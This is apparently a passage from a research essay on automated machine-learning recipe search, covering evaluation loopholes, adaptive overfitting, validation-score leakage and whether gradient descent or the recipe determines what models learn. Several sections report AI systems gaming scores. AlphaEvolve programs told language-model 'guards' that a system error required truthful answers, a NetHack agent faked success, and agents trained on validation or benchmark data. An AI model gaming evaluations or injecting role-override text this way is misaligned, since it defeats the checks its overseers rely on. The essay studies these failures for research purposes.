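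In a puzzle about doors and guards, AlphaEvolve's programs questioned cheap language models that played the guards. Each program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of doors and guards. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because the models got confused by questions of the form "If I asked you whether X, would you say yes?"

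The system's notes show that it identified the guards as the problem. It first reworded its questions to make them easier to follow, which raised the winnings to $94. It then proposed attacking the simulation by telling the models to abandon their roles. One version claimed that a system error required the guard to answer truthfully and earned $103, and a more forceful version earned the full $110.

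The final program gets the highest possible score but no longer solves the puzzle. This edge solution depends on the scorer's use of cheap language models to play the guards, so knowledge of logic puzzles would not have suggested it. But the winnings also rose step by step as the wording changed, so past scores favored the same changes as the diagnosis. A search that kept rewording the questions at random might also have found the solution, but later.

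Georgiev and colleagues mention another loophole that takes even less insight to exploit. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a scoring program may check this only at a finite number of points. If negative values improve the score, any numerical optimizer can push the function below zero between those points, even if it has no information about the check.

### Flaws found without understanding

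A search does not need understanding to find a flaw in an evaluation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, and one of the best counterexamples to the directed-search thesis dates from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, by controlling a board of switches that connected transistors. They removed the capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a circuit, to force the algorithm to find an unusual design.

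Circuits scored higher for producing any output signal at all, for oscillating close to 25,000 cycles per second, and for staying steady over samples of two milliseconds. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency jumped around. The algorithm had built a radio that used metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which happened to be steady for long enough to satisfy the test. It reached this solution, which its designers had not imagined, without a model of radio waves, the laboratory or its own scoring rule.

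In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom*, then used CMA-ES to set the weights of a small controller that played inside the imitation. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped monsters from firing and put out fireballs as they formed. A strategy like this fails in the real game, which doesn't have this flaw.

Both are score-guided searches, so they don't show that a blind sweep would have done as well. In the radio experiment, even amplified noise earned credit, so a poor receiver scored higher than a dead circuit and the algorithm could improve it gradually. The thesis is stronger for flaws that a search can't reach through gradual improvement. One example is running the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, since no small change to a training recipe leads towards it.

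A third account from the same collection comes closer to comparing searchers. One task in the dungeon game *NetHack* is to reach the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to create extra rewards for a learning agent, which succeeded 40% of the time, far better than earlier methods. The agent usually stayed on the first level, where it ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Nearby monsters then changed their appearance at random, and the agent waited until one looked like the Oracle, which the scoring code counted as success.

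Earlier algorithms had not found the flaw in the same environment. The researchers suspected that rewards based on a language model's knowledge had led the agent to explore rarer parts of the game. If so, better guidance made the agent more likely to reach the flaw, though no part of the system had a hypothesis about how the scoring code worked. The comparison is only suggestive because the earlier algorithms also differed in other ways.

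### The missing baseline

None of these cases measures how much less often a blind sweep would reach the same flaw. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with two people, and Rank and colleagues compared theirs with untrained models and finished assistants. Neither study included a random search with the same budget. Wen and colleagues argue from their development work that agents should beat evolutionary search because agents can read the logs. However, they give no figures, and their argument is about finding good ideas, not flaws.

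An ordinary sweep would also be a poor control. It can't write tests for a program or edit a configuration file, so its p for those exploits is zero. Comparing it with an agent that edits code would mostly measure the difference in what each may change. A better experiment would run two copies of the same agent with the same freedom and tell only one of them how the scoring works. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in this way, but they measured how quickly agents reached a given score, not how often they exploited a flaw.

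Researchers could measure p directly for exploits that a sweep can reach, such as the leaked function-calling questions. They would have to fix the sweep's list of data sets before looking for leaks, because the result would depend on which ones they included. The judge flagged Opus 4.6 in 14% of its runs. Researchers would need about 210 ten-hour sweeps with no violations to show with 95% confidence that a sweep breaks the rules at most a tenth as often. That would cost up to about $6,300, based on Rank and colleagues' estimate of up to $30 of processor time per run. Showing a rate at most a hundredth as high would take about 2,100 sweeps with no violations and cost up to about $63,000.

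## Why repeated use of a validation score often causes little overfitting

Using the same validation set many times can also make a search's results misleading, even if there is no bug and no rule is broken. Each score reveals a little about which examples happen to be in the set. If the searcher uses those scores to choose its next recipe, later recipes can come to fit the quirks of those examples, and their scores then improve more than their performance on new data. This is called adaptive overfitting. An agent is in theory more prone to it than a blind sweep, which ignores the scores until it picks a winner, but the effect has usually been small in practice for both people and agents.

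### How scores leak information

If 500 submissions answer 5,000 yes-or-no validation questions by coin flip, the best will score about 52%. A participant can score much higher by swapping every yes and no in the submissions that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of all 500 on each question. The vote scores about 60%, although it contains nothing that would help with new questions. It scores this high because it combines the slight lean of each submission towards the correct validation answers. With k submissions and n questions, the inflation from voting grows roughly as √(k/n), while the inflation from picking the best grows only as √(ln k / n).

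Theorists asked how much protection is possible if the analyst can access the data only through an algorithm. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that the number of adaptively chosen quantities one can estimate accurately grows exponentially with the sample size. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved the known bounds and described a link to differential privacy, a condition that limits how much any one person's data can affect an answer and that also guards against this kind of overfitting. However, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient algorithm can give useful answers to many more than n² adaptive questions, where n is the sample size.

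Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, got around this limit by requiring a machine-learning competition's leaderboard to be accurate only about each team's best result. Their method compares every submission with the team's best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can change only about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. The coin-flip attack fails because the leaderboard never shows the slight differences in score that the attack relies on. The worst-case error grows with the number of submissions, k, as (log k)^(1/3), compared with √k for an ordinary leaderboard.

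Blum and Hardt then replayed the submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions. The ordinary leaderboard had hardly overfitted, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes two larger studies from 2019 that also found less overfitting than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but models that scored higher on the old test sets mostly scored higher on the new ones too, so adaptive overfitting was probably not the main cause of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

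Several things may explain these results. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions contain far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck. Tests with many classes are also harder to attack than yes-or-no tests, and ordinary researchers don't build their models by combining random guesses.

### A bound based on description length

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, which is that successful recipes are short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but what survives is often one line naming an architecture, an optimizer and a few settings. If the search could have ended in only a limited number of such lines, it had only a limited number of chances to match the accidents of the validation set. The bound they use makes this exact:

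|validation error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2|M| / δ) / (2n) )

M is the set of all descriptions the search could have produced, and |M| is its size. M is fixed before anyone looks at the validation set, which has n examples. The true error is the average error over the whole population the examples come from, and the error on each example must lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every description in M at once, so it holds for whichever one the search picks.

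The proof starts with a single description fixed in advance, which produces a model that does not depend on the validation set. The model's validation error is therefore a sample average, and the probability that it differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens for at least one of the |M| descriptions is at most |M| times that, or 2|M|e^(−2nε²). Setting this product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

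With 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, it gives these margins:

| What the search passes on | Number of possibilities | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe, fixed in advance | 1 | 1.9 points |
| The best of 500 recipes, all fixed in advance | 500 | 3.1 points |
| A record of up to 50 "better or not" answers, with at most seven improvements | About 118 million | 4.7 points |
| A prompt of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | Up to 10^165 | 19.6 points |

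Because of the logarithm, 118 million possibilities widen the margin only two and a half times. But the bound in the last row is too loose to be reassuring, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, including gibberish, while real prompts use a small technical vocabulary. For short prompts, the evidence that overfitting is small comes from their experiments.

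### Reproducing a recipe from 32 tokens

The experiments rely on the fact that an agent, unlike a human researcher, can forget everything. One copy of Claude Opus, the explorer, improved a model over many runs. It saw validation scores but never the validation examples. Each new best score counted as a checkpoint. A second copy read the explorer's logs and code and summarized the recipe in at most 64 or 32 tokens. A third copy, the reproducer, received only this summary and the training data, and was not allowed to tune anything. The eight tasks included predicting incomes from census data, classifying images and training a small language model.

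With a 32-token summary, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Doubling the summary length to 64 tokens gave the same count. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out important details.

The 5% criterion is easy to meet on some tasks. Reproducers given an empty summary reached 91.1% on a sentiment test and 79.2% on the census data. The best models from a later search on the same tasks reached 94.3% and 81.9%, so reproducers with no recipe would probably have passed. Those two tasks accounted for eight of the 38 successes. The gene-expression task is more convincing, because reproducers with an empty summary reached 61.8% and the later search reached 74.9%.

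The most detailed evidence comes from the language-modelling task, where the explorer made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Its result held up when the summary was compressed to 16 tokens but got much worse at eight, which left no room for the batch size and two details of the architecture. So the summaries carried some information, but not much. A few characters can specify an optimizer and its learning rate because the reproducer already knows what the optimizer is. One CIFAR-10 summary describes a standard image network, its layer sizes and a few training settings, all of which a textbook would cover.

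Bertran and colleagues also limited the feedback the explorer received. In a variant of the Ladder, it learned only whether each model beat the best so far, which is one bit per run. On held-out data, over three runs per task, it matched or slightly outperformed the explorer that saw full scores on all eight tasks. The agents evidently made little use of the exact scores, because the approaches they were comparing differed enough that a yes or no, combined with their knowledge of training, was enough to choose between them. This version also gives a usable guarantee for the explorer's own models. On the five classification tasks, a tighter form of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and the observed gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were between 0 and 1.9 points.

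The guarantees assume that information about the validation set can reach the final model only through the summary or the one-bit answers. A language model that had memorized the validation examples during training would violate this assumption. Bertran and colleagues think memorization is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and very short summaries failed. They concede that only data newer than the model could settle the question.

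### Agents with access to the validation examples

If short recipes explain the lack of overfitting, gains that come from overfitting shouldn't survive compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told the explorers to maximize validation accuracy by any means and gave them the labeled validation examples. On five of the eight tasks, they also made overfitting easier. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and added 10% label noise.

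At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The agents had trained on the validation examples by mixing them into the training data, fine-tuning on them at the end, or switching to them entirely for a second phase. At all 38 checkpoints, reproducers with summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to match the explorer. They also failed at 6 of the other 64. Used as a test for overfitting, the method therefore detected every case, with a false positive rate of 9%.

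The test detects gains that depend on data the reproducer lacks, though, which is slightly different from detecting a long recipe. "Train on the validation set" takes only a few tokens, but it doesn't help a reproducer that has no validation set, and reproducers were instructed to ignore any such advice anyway.

In Bertran and colleagues' study of directed search, agents given a neutral instruction and only scores stayed among short, conventional recipes. Similarly, Jaffe and Sherburn found no new components in the solutions they classified. The same kind of agent overfitted heavily when given the examples and told to win. Because Bertran and colleagues changed both conditions together, their experiment can't show how an agent told to win would behave with access to scores alone. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents inferred labels from a scoring server, which suggests that hiding the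 examples is only a partial defence.

### Validation scores that misled agents

Results from MLE-bench, a benchmark of Kaggle competitions, look less reassuring. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on 22 of its tasks for 24 hours each. The agents chose their final submissions by validation score. Choosing by the hidden test score would have raised their medal rates (the share of attempts that would earn at least a bronze medal) by 9 to 13 percentage points. For one agent, validation results kept improving through the day while test results levelled off and slipped a little.

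Most of the loss from relying on validation scores came when the agents chose which model to submit. Toledo and colleagues also let the test score guide the entire search, which raised the medal rate by 9.4 to 16.6 points depending on the agent. For the two agents with broader search methods, using the test score only for the final choice recovered the full gain. For two greedy agents, which always built on the current best model, it recovered more than 60%. So the agents had usually found a better model than the one they submitted. Submitting the three models with the best validation scores and counting the best test result among them recovered much of the difference.

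The gap of 9 to 13 points overstates how much overfitting occurred. The highest test score among many candidates is usually high partly by luck, so this comparison would show a gap even if the agents had never looked at a validation score before the end.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, traced much of the problem to the way agents in the earlier set-up computed and reported their own validation scores, often on a different data split each time. A weak model could win because of a lucky split, and a bug in an agent's scoring code could produce a perfect score that no later model could beat.

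The new system divides the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final model. It hides the labels of both 10% parts from the agents and scores every candidate in a separate program. Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured performance by percentile rank, the share of human competitors that the agent would have beaten. On 30 competitions, the new evaluation added 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. Without it, the agents made no progress between 24 and 72 hours.

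Choosing the final model on the same data used for the search made almost no difference, although it should have gone badly if the agents had been fitting random quirks of that data. Test results kept improving either way, even though every candidate was now scored on the same examples, which meant more reuse of one validation set than before. A fixed set also makes comparisons fairer, since an unusually hard example counts against all candidates alike. The system's choices still fell about four percentile points short of the best possible ones by test score, partly because of luck in the test set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't rule out that real overfitting will appear as agents get more computing power.

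A more controlled comparison also found moderate gaps. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agent designs on 18 research tasks, three times each, with the same language model (GPT-5.4) and 100 experiments per run. They expressed each improvement over the starting code as a fraction of the metric's full range, so a gain of 0.19 in accuracy means 19 percentage points. The validation–test gap is the absolute difference between the improvements on validation and test data.

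| Agent design | Average test improvement | Average validation–test gap | Gap as a share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (AI Scientist v2) | 0.193 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Keep-or-discard search (*autoresearch*) | 0.192 | 0.033 | 17% |
| Tree search (AIDE) | 0.178 | 0.027 | 15% |
| Evolutionary search (OpenEvolve) | 0.151 | 0.045 | 30% |
| Parallel ideas (AI Scientist v1) | 0.132 | 0.036 | 27% |
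| Monte Carlo tree search (AIRA) | 0.132 | 0.040 | 30% |

The gaps are much smaller than the gains, so most of the agents' improvement was probably real. But the gaps are too large to ignore when two recipes score within a few points of each other. The measure is an absolute difference, so it includes cases where the test result was better than the validation result. It also can't separate overfitting from ordinary differences between the two data sets.

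### Overtuning in blind and score-guided searches

A blind sweep can also end with a worse recipe than it had earlier. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and define it as

overtuning = test error of the current winner − lowest test error of any winner so far

where the "winner" at each point is the recipe with the best validation score. Suppose the default recipe has a test error of 20%, an early winner gets down to 15%, and the final winner, despite its better validation score, has 16%. The overtuning is one percentage point. Relative to the five points that the search had gained at its best, it is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the search ended with something worse than the default.

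Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, all random searches or fixed grids. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which tuning hardly improved on the default. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, but about 10% lost everything they had gained. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some.

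In a collection of random searches with 500 trials each, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 nearly halved the odds of overtuning. Averaging over many splits of the data, instead of relying on one, cut the odds by more than a third.

The same collection included two kinds of Bayesian optimization, which, unlike random search, uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. Compared with random search, the odds of any overtuning were 9% and 21% higher, but when overtuning did occur, it was about a quarter smaller. One of the two methods also had clearly lower test regret, meaning that its final choice came closer to the best recipe it had tried. Schneider and colleagues also describe a study by Schröder and colleagues (2025), which found a wider gap between validation and test scores for Bayesian optimization than for random search, but slightly better test results. On this evidence, using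 the scores to guide the search makes validation results slightly more optimistic, but the better recipes make up for it. Neither comparison included a language-model agent.

### Flaws that validation and test data share

All of this concerns whether a score on one set of examples predicts the score on others. A developer wants to know something further, which is whether a high score means a good model. If the goal could be put on the same scale as the metric, the difference would split into two parts:

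validation score − goal = (validation score − true score) + (true score − goal)

The "true score" is the metric's average over all the data that the examples represent. The description-length bound does not include the goal. It limits only the first bracket, and more validation data shrinks only that bracket.

A recipe can therefore generalize perfectly and still be an edge solution. A recipe that exploits the five-minute limit in *autoresearch* would keep its high score on fresh text and when someone else reproduces it, because those tests use the same limit. The same is true of choosing the most common answer to each maths problem, one of the shortcuts that passed out-of-distribution tests. That rule fits easily into 32 tokens, so it would also pass a compression test.

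A recipe with a short description can also be unusual. Singling out a one-in-a-million region takes 19.9 bits, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits, so two tokens could be enough. The accidents of 5,000 particular examples have no short summary, but the exploits that directed search is best at finding are likely to be short, because an agent that has understood a weakness in the metric can usually state it in a sentence.

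## The case that gradient descent determines what a model learns

An agent can only choose a training recipe, and gradient descent then produces the model. Even if the agent can state a metric's weakness in one sentence, it can't put that knowledge directly into the model's weights. Some researchers conclude that gradient descent determines what models learn more than any search over recipes does.

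### From the score to the weights

The argument has four steps:

1. The outer loop's score never enters the weights. In *autoresearch*, the program computes the validation score after the last update, when the weights no longer change.
2. Every update comes from the gradient of the objective on the training data.
3. The outer loop can only keep or discard the finished model.
4. It can therefore choose only among models that gradient descent produces.

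The first step has exceptions. Population-based training copies the weights of high-scoring runs, so the scores affect where later updates start. A developer can also put the metric into the objective, as reinforcement learning does with reward. In both cases, gradient descent still determines most of what the model learns.

Searches that try to replace gradient descent use much more compute. In *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help*, Kumaresan (2026) estimates that evolving a network's weights or structure takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the gradient-based inner loop. Developers usually find out whether evolution beat a less compute-intensive alternative only after running it.

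### Turner, Pope and Belrose

The AI-safety researcher Alex Turner defends something close to the second step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner disputes the assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward, and writes instead that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, and those mostly concern trash.

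Turner argues that selection for reward is equally selection for everything that goes along with it, in reply to the objection that training selects agents with high reward and so should favour agents that seek reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, an outer loop that keeps the best-scoring models favours every trait that accompanies a high score, and selection alone does not determine which of those traits a model has.

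Turner's essay is about one family of training algorithms, in which reward directly shapes the weight updates. A recipe's score affects the weights less directly, so applying the argument to recipe search goes beyond the essay. The claim also concerns what a trained agent wants, so it is compatible with agents finding unintended ways to score well.

Quintin Pope addresses the argument about recipes more directly. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope writes of AI developers that "we don't waste our compute on massive amounts of incredibly inefficient neural architecture search", and puts hyperparameter tuning in the same category. Pope's view is that training one big model is the best known way to get capability for the money. That judgment now looks dated, because the best agents in *TasteVal* beat human experts at finding recipes, at a small fraction of the cost.

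Pope also objects to Yudkowsky's use of evolution as a warning about AI. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection favoured reproduction and still produced people who use contraception. Pope answers that selection acts on the genome, which corresponds to the training code, while people's knowledge and desires form in their brains during their lives, as a model's knowledge and desires form in its weights. Pope notes that when a generation of animals dies, everything it learned is lost. An outer loop that deletes each finished model loses what the model learned in much the same way, except that an agent can keep notes.

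Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize arguments that infer what training will produce from the number of possibilities. Their counterexample is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. More than 10^430,096,561 functions answer those problems correctly, and practically all of them fail on other sums. Yet such networks generalize to new sums, so training doesn't pick among the functions with equal probability. Belrose and Pope describe virtually all AIs as "shaped by gradient descent to mimic some training data distribution".

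Critics in the comments replied that a sensible count gives more weight to simpler functions, which also leads to the prediction that networks will generalize. On either view, the number of strange models that would fit a data set is weak evidence of how often training produces one. That frequency depends on the learner's inductive bias, which researchers have measured.

### Why networks favour simple functions

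A network's function is the output it gives for every possible input. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions have vastly more such settings than others.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied a tiny network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Without doing any training, they drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies fit the formula

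P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128)

where r is a function's rank, from the most common to the rarest. This gives the most common function a probability of 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41. The far end is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't reveal anything so rare. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that their tables of outputs compressed well.

This preference helps only when the task is simple too. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on complex, random-looking targets, it generalized badly.

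Does training preserve the preference? Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two ways of getting a network that fits its training data. One was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch form. The other was to draw random weights and keep only the networks that make no mistakes on the training data. Under the second method, a function f that fits the data turns up with probability

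P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

Here P(f) is the chance that random weights produce f, and P(data) is the chance that they produce any function that fits the data. Drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 examples is infeasible, so the researchers approximated this sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of a very wide network.

In the main experiment, the network classified handwritten digits as odd or even. It was trained on 10,000 images and tested on 100 others. The researchers treated each way of labelling those 100 images as a separate function, giving about 1.3 × 10^30 possible functions. They trained the network a million times from different random starting weights and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

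The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under each method. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. SGD had a slightly higher average test error, 1.88% against 1.61% for random sampling.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training begins. This weakens the case for crediting gradient descent in particular. A procedure without gradients would have produced nearly the same models, if it were feasible to run, because the architecture, which is part of the training recipe, makes some functions so much more likely than others.

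### Training without gradients

On very small problems, researchers can sample weights at random directly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network got every training example right, a method called guess-and-check. The resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy a far larger volume of weight space than those that don't.

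Chiang and colleagues had to keep their experiments tiny. They used two classes, between 2 and 32 training examples, and a network with over 10,000 weights. If random networks labelled each example by coin flip, only one in 4.3 billion would get all 32 right.

An earlier test used a more realistic network, but 11 of its 13 training methods relied on gradients. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang, Emam and colleagues trained an image classifier with each method. All 13 versions generalized far better than a simple linear model, though not equally well.

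Later work on random sampling gave conflicting results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe a 2024 study by Peleg and Hein in which networks found by guess-and-check generalized worse than networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier success to how Chiang and colleagues had set the initial weights and scaled the loss. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, found that typical networks with low training error generally did better than SGD-trained ones. Using a sampling method from physics, they studied networks with up to a million weights. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one of their examples it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

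Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues many more. They tested the range in between with networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The task was to sort images of digits or clothing into ten classes.

Guess-and-check can't find a network that fits 600 such images. Pakman and colleagues instead used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Let g be the current estimate of how many networks share the present network's training and test accuracy, and g′ the same estimate for the proposed one. The walk accepts the change with probability

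min(1, g / g′)

After each step, the program raises its estimate for the accuracies it has just visited, which pushes the walk towards rarer kinds of network. Once it visits all kinds about equally often, the estimates show how common each kind is. The slowest search took 645 hours.

The next table averages the test accuracies over three architectures and two data sets:

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them all | Network trained with SGD |
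|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| 300 | 65.2% | 75.5% |
| 600 | 71.0% | 79.5% |

With 30 images, gradient descent finds networks about 23 percentage points better than the typical network that fits the data, but with 600 the lead shrinks to about 8 points. Pakman and colleagues see a steady transition in which the architecture's bias takes over as data grows. The results only partly support this, because nearly all the narrowing happened by 300 images, and between 300 and 600 the gap grew in three of the six combinations. Gradient descent may keep a lasting advantage in networks like these.

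Architecture also affects how guess-and-check compares with gradient descent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified relative of a neural network, and proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

Nobody can sample language models this way. But in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random starting weights would already behave almost exactly like a trained language model with 31 million weights. Their estimate for that model doesn't show whether other models that fit the text equally well would be more or less likely to arise at random.

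So the experiments don't show how much of the bias comes from gradient descent and how much from the architecture. The distinction hardly matters for a sweep that varies only learning rates and batch sizes, because such a sweep changes neither one and so keeps most of the bias.

### How much ordinary recipe changes alter behaviour

The million training runs by Mingard and colleagues also show how closely separately trained networks agree. The networks had an average error rate of 1.88%. On a yes-or-no question, two networks disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so their average rate of disagreement is at most 2 × 1.88%, or about 3.8%. Two networks that differed only in the random seed therefore agreed on at least 96% of the test images on average.

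That figure alone is unsurprising, because accurate networks have to agree on most images. The short list of functions is stronger evidence, because it means the networks also made the same mistakes. There are 4,950 ways to get two of 100 images wrong, so random errors would have spread the runs over thousands of functions instead of a few tens.

Changing the optimizer made small but measurable differences to how often each function appeared. Changing the batch size also had an effect, but adjusting the learning rate could compensate for it. One of the larger differences came from switching to the Adagrad optimizer and training for 64 more passes through the data after the network had stopped making mistakes on the training data. The average test error was 1.53%, compared with 1.88% for plain SGD. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order.

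They can still matter a lot to a developer. Going from 1.88% to 1.53% removes almost a fifth of the errors, and much of recipe search consists of collecting gains of this size. On the clothing images, adding max-pooling, a standard component, to the architecture lowered the error from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also made one particular function, which makes a single mistake, much more likely under both SGD and random sampling, so the change improved the network's inductive bias itself. In these experiments, though, every version learned recognizably the same task, and the recipes differed mainly in how well the network performed it.

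That finding depends on having plenty of data. When Pakman and colleagues trained one of their networks on 30 digits, its accuracy averaged 46% but varied by about 10 points either way. Mingard and colleagues also compared networks only on test images from the same source as the training images. Two networks that match on all 100 test images could behave differently on a blurred digit or a letter of the alphabet. Small image classifiers are also a poor guide to how two large language models would differ in, for example, how readily they break a rule.

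Reinforcement learning is a clearer exception. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues tuned a simulated cheetah that learned to cartwheel under some hyperparameters and to run under others, with the same reward throughout. Hyperparameters have more influence in reinforcement learning because the agent gathers its own training data. A setting that makes the agent stumble in a new way early on changes the data that gradient descent trains it on next. In ordinary supervised training, the network's behavior doesn't affect the data.

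### The mechanism and its input

One can accept the first three steps of the argument and still think that the recipe matters most. Gradient descent and the recipe can both determine what the model learns, because gradient descent is the mechanism and the recipe is nearly all of its input. If someone swaps all the labels in the odd-or-even task, the same network, trained by the same algorithm with the same settings, will call odd digits even. Gradient descent made every change to the weights in both runs, but the whole difference between the models comes from the data.

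The fourth step, that the outer loop can choose only among the models gradient descent produces, is true but much less restrictive than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues, in an experiment cited by Mingard and colleagues, trained networks to fit completely random labels for a large collection of images, with only a moderate increase in training effort. If gradient descent can fit labels with no pattern, an outer loop that chooses the labels can obtain almost any behaviour on the training images.

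Changing the objective can affect what a network learns just as much. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a second set of images. The network still classified its training images almost perfectly, but it scored below 53% on new images, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks often had weights close to those of the good ones. Belrose and Pope use the result to show that terrible networks exist and that training normally avoids them. It also shows that gradient descent will find them if the loss rewards bad performance.

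A much smaller change can be enough. One commenter on the essay cites Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this.

An outer loop can even change the inductive bias. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) used simulated evolution to shape networks before they learned anything, and report that this changed how the networks later learned. In eLife's assessment, the evidence is incomplete. If the result holds up, it is evidence against the view that an outer loop only sorts finished models.

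Inductive bias still limits what a recipe can do, by making some functions expensive to teach. Pakman and colleagues explain why for guess-and-check. If random weights produce the target function with probability P(f), the search goes through roughly 1/P(f) candidates before it hits the target. The number of training examples needed to rule out the wrong candidates then grows in proportion to

ln(1 / P(f))

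A function that random weights produce once in 10^30 draws takes about 15 times as many examples to learn as one produced once in 100. To the extent that SGD behaves like random sampling, an outer loop can teach a network an unnatural function, but it has to supply many more examples.

The reply also affects how reassuring the results about generalization are. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the essayist SE Gyges argues that AI developers do not draw minds at random, because training targets generally come from human data and new systems resemble their predecessors. Both facts depend on the training methods people choose, so they are less reassuring about a searcher that departs from the usual methods because it has worked out what a metric rewards.

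The gradient-descent thesis therefore holds up better or worse depending on what the outer loop is allowed to change. It describes the search over 14 hyperparameters by Ferreira and colleagues fairly well, because the data and the objective stayed fixed and the recipes mostly affected how much a network could learn in five minutes. It describes *PostTrainBench* poorly, because agents there found their own data. The MiniMax agent that trained its model on benchmark questions did not need an unusual learning rate or architecture to target the test.

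## How the choice of training data changes what gradient descent learns

A developer can control much of what a model learns by choosing its training examples, without changing the learning algorithm. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines the general problem as finding the best training set for producing a target model with a given learning algorithm. Ordinary machine learning does the reverse, starting with known data to find an unknown model.

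### Machine teaching

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give a small example. A learner has to locate a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. The correct label is "no" for numbers below the threshold and "yes" for the rest, and the learner picks any threshold that fits its examples. The number of examples it needs to get within 0.001 depends on who chooses them:

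- With random examples, it needs on the order of 1,000. The threshold could be anywhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", and n random numbers are about 1/n apart.
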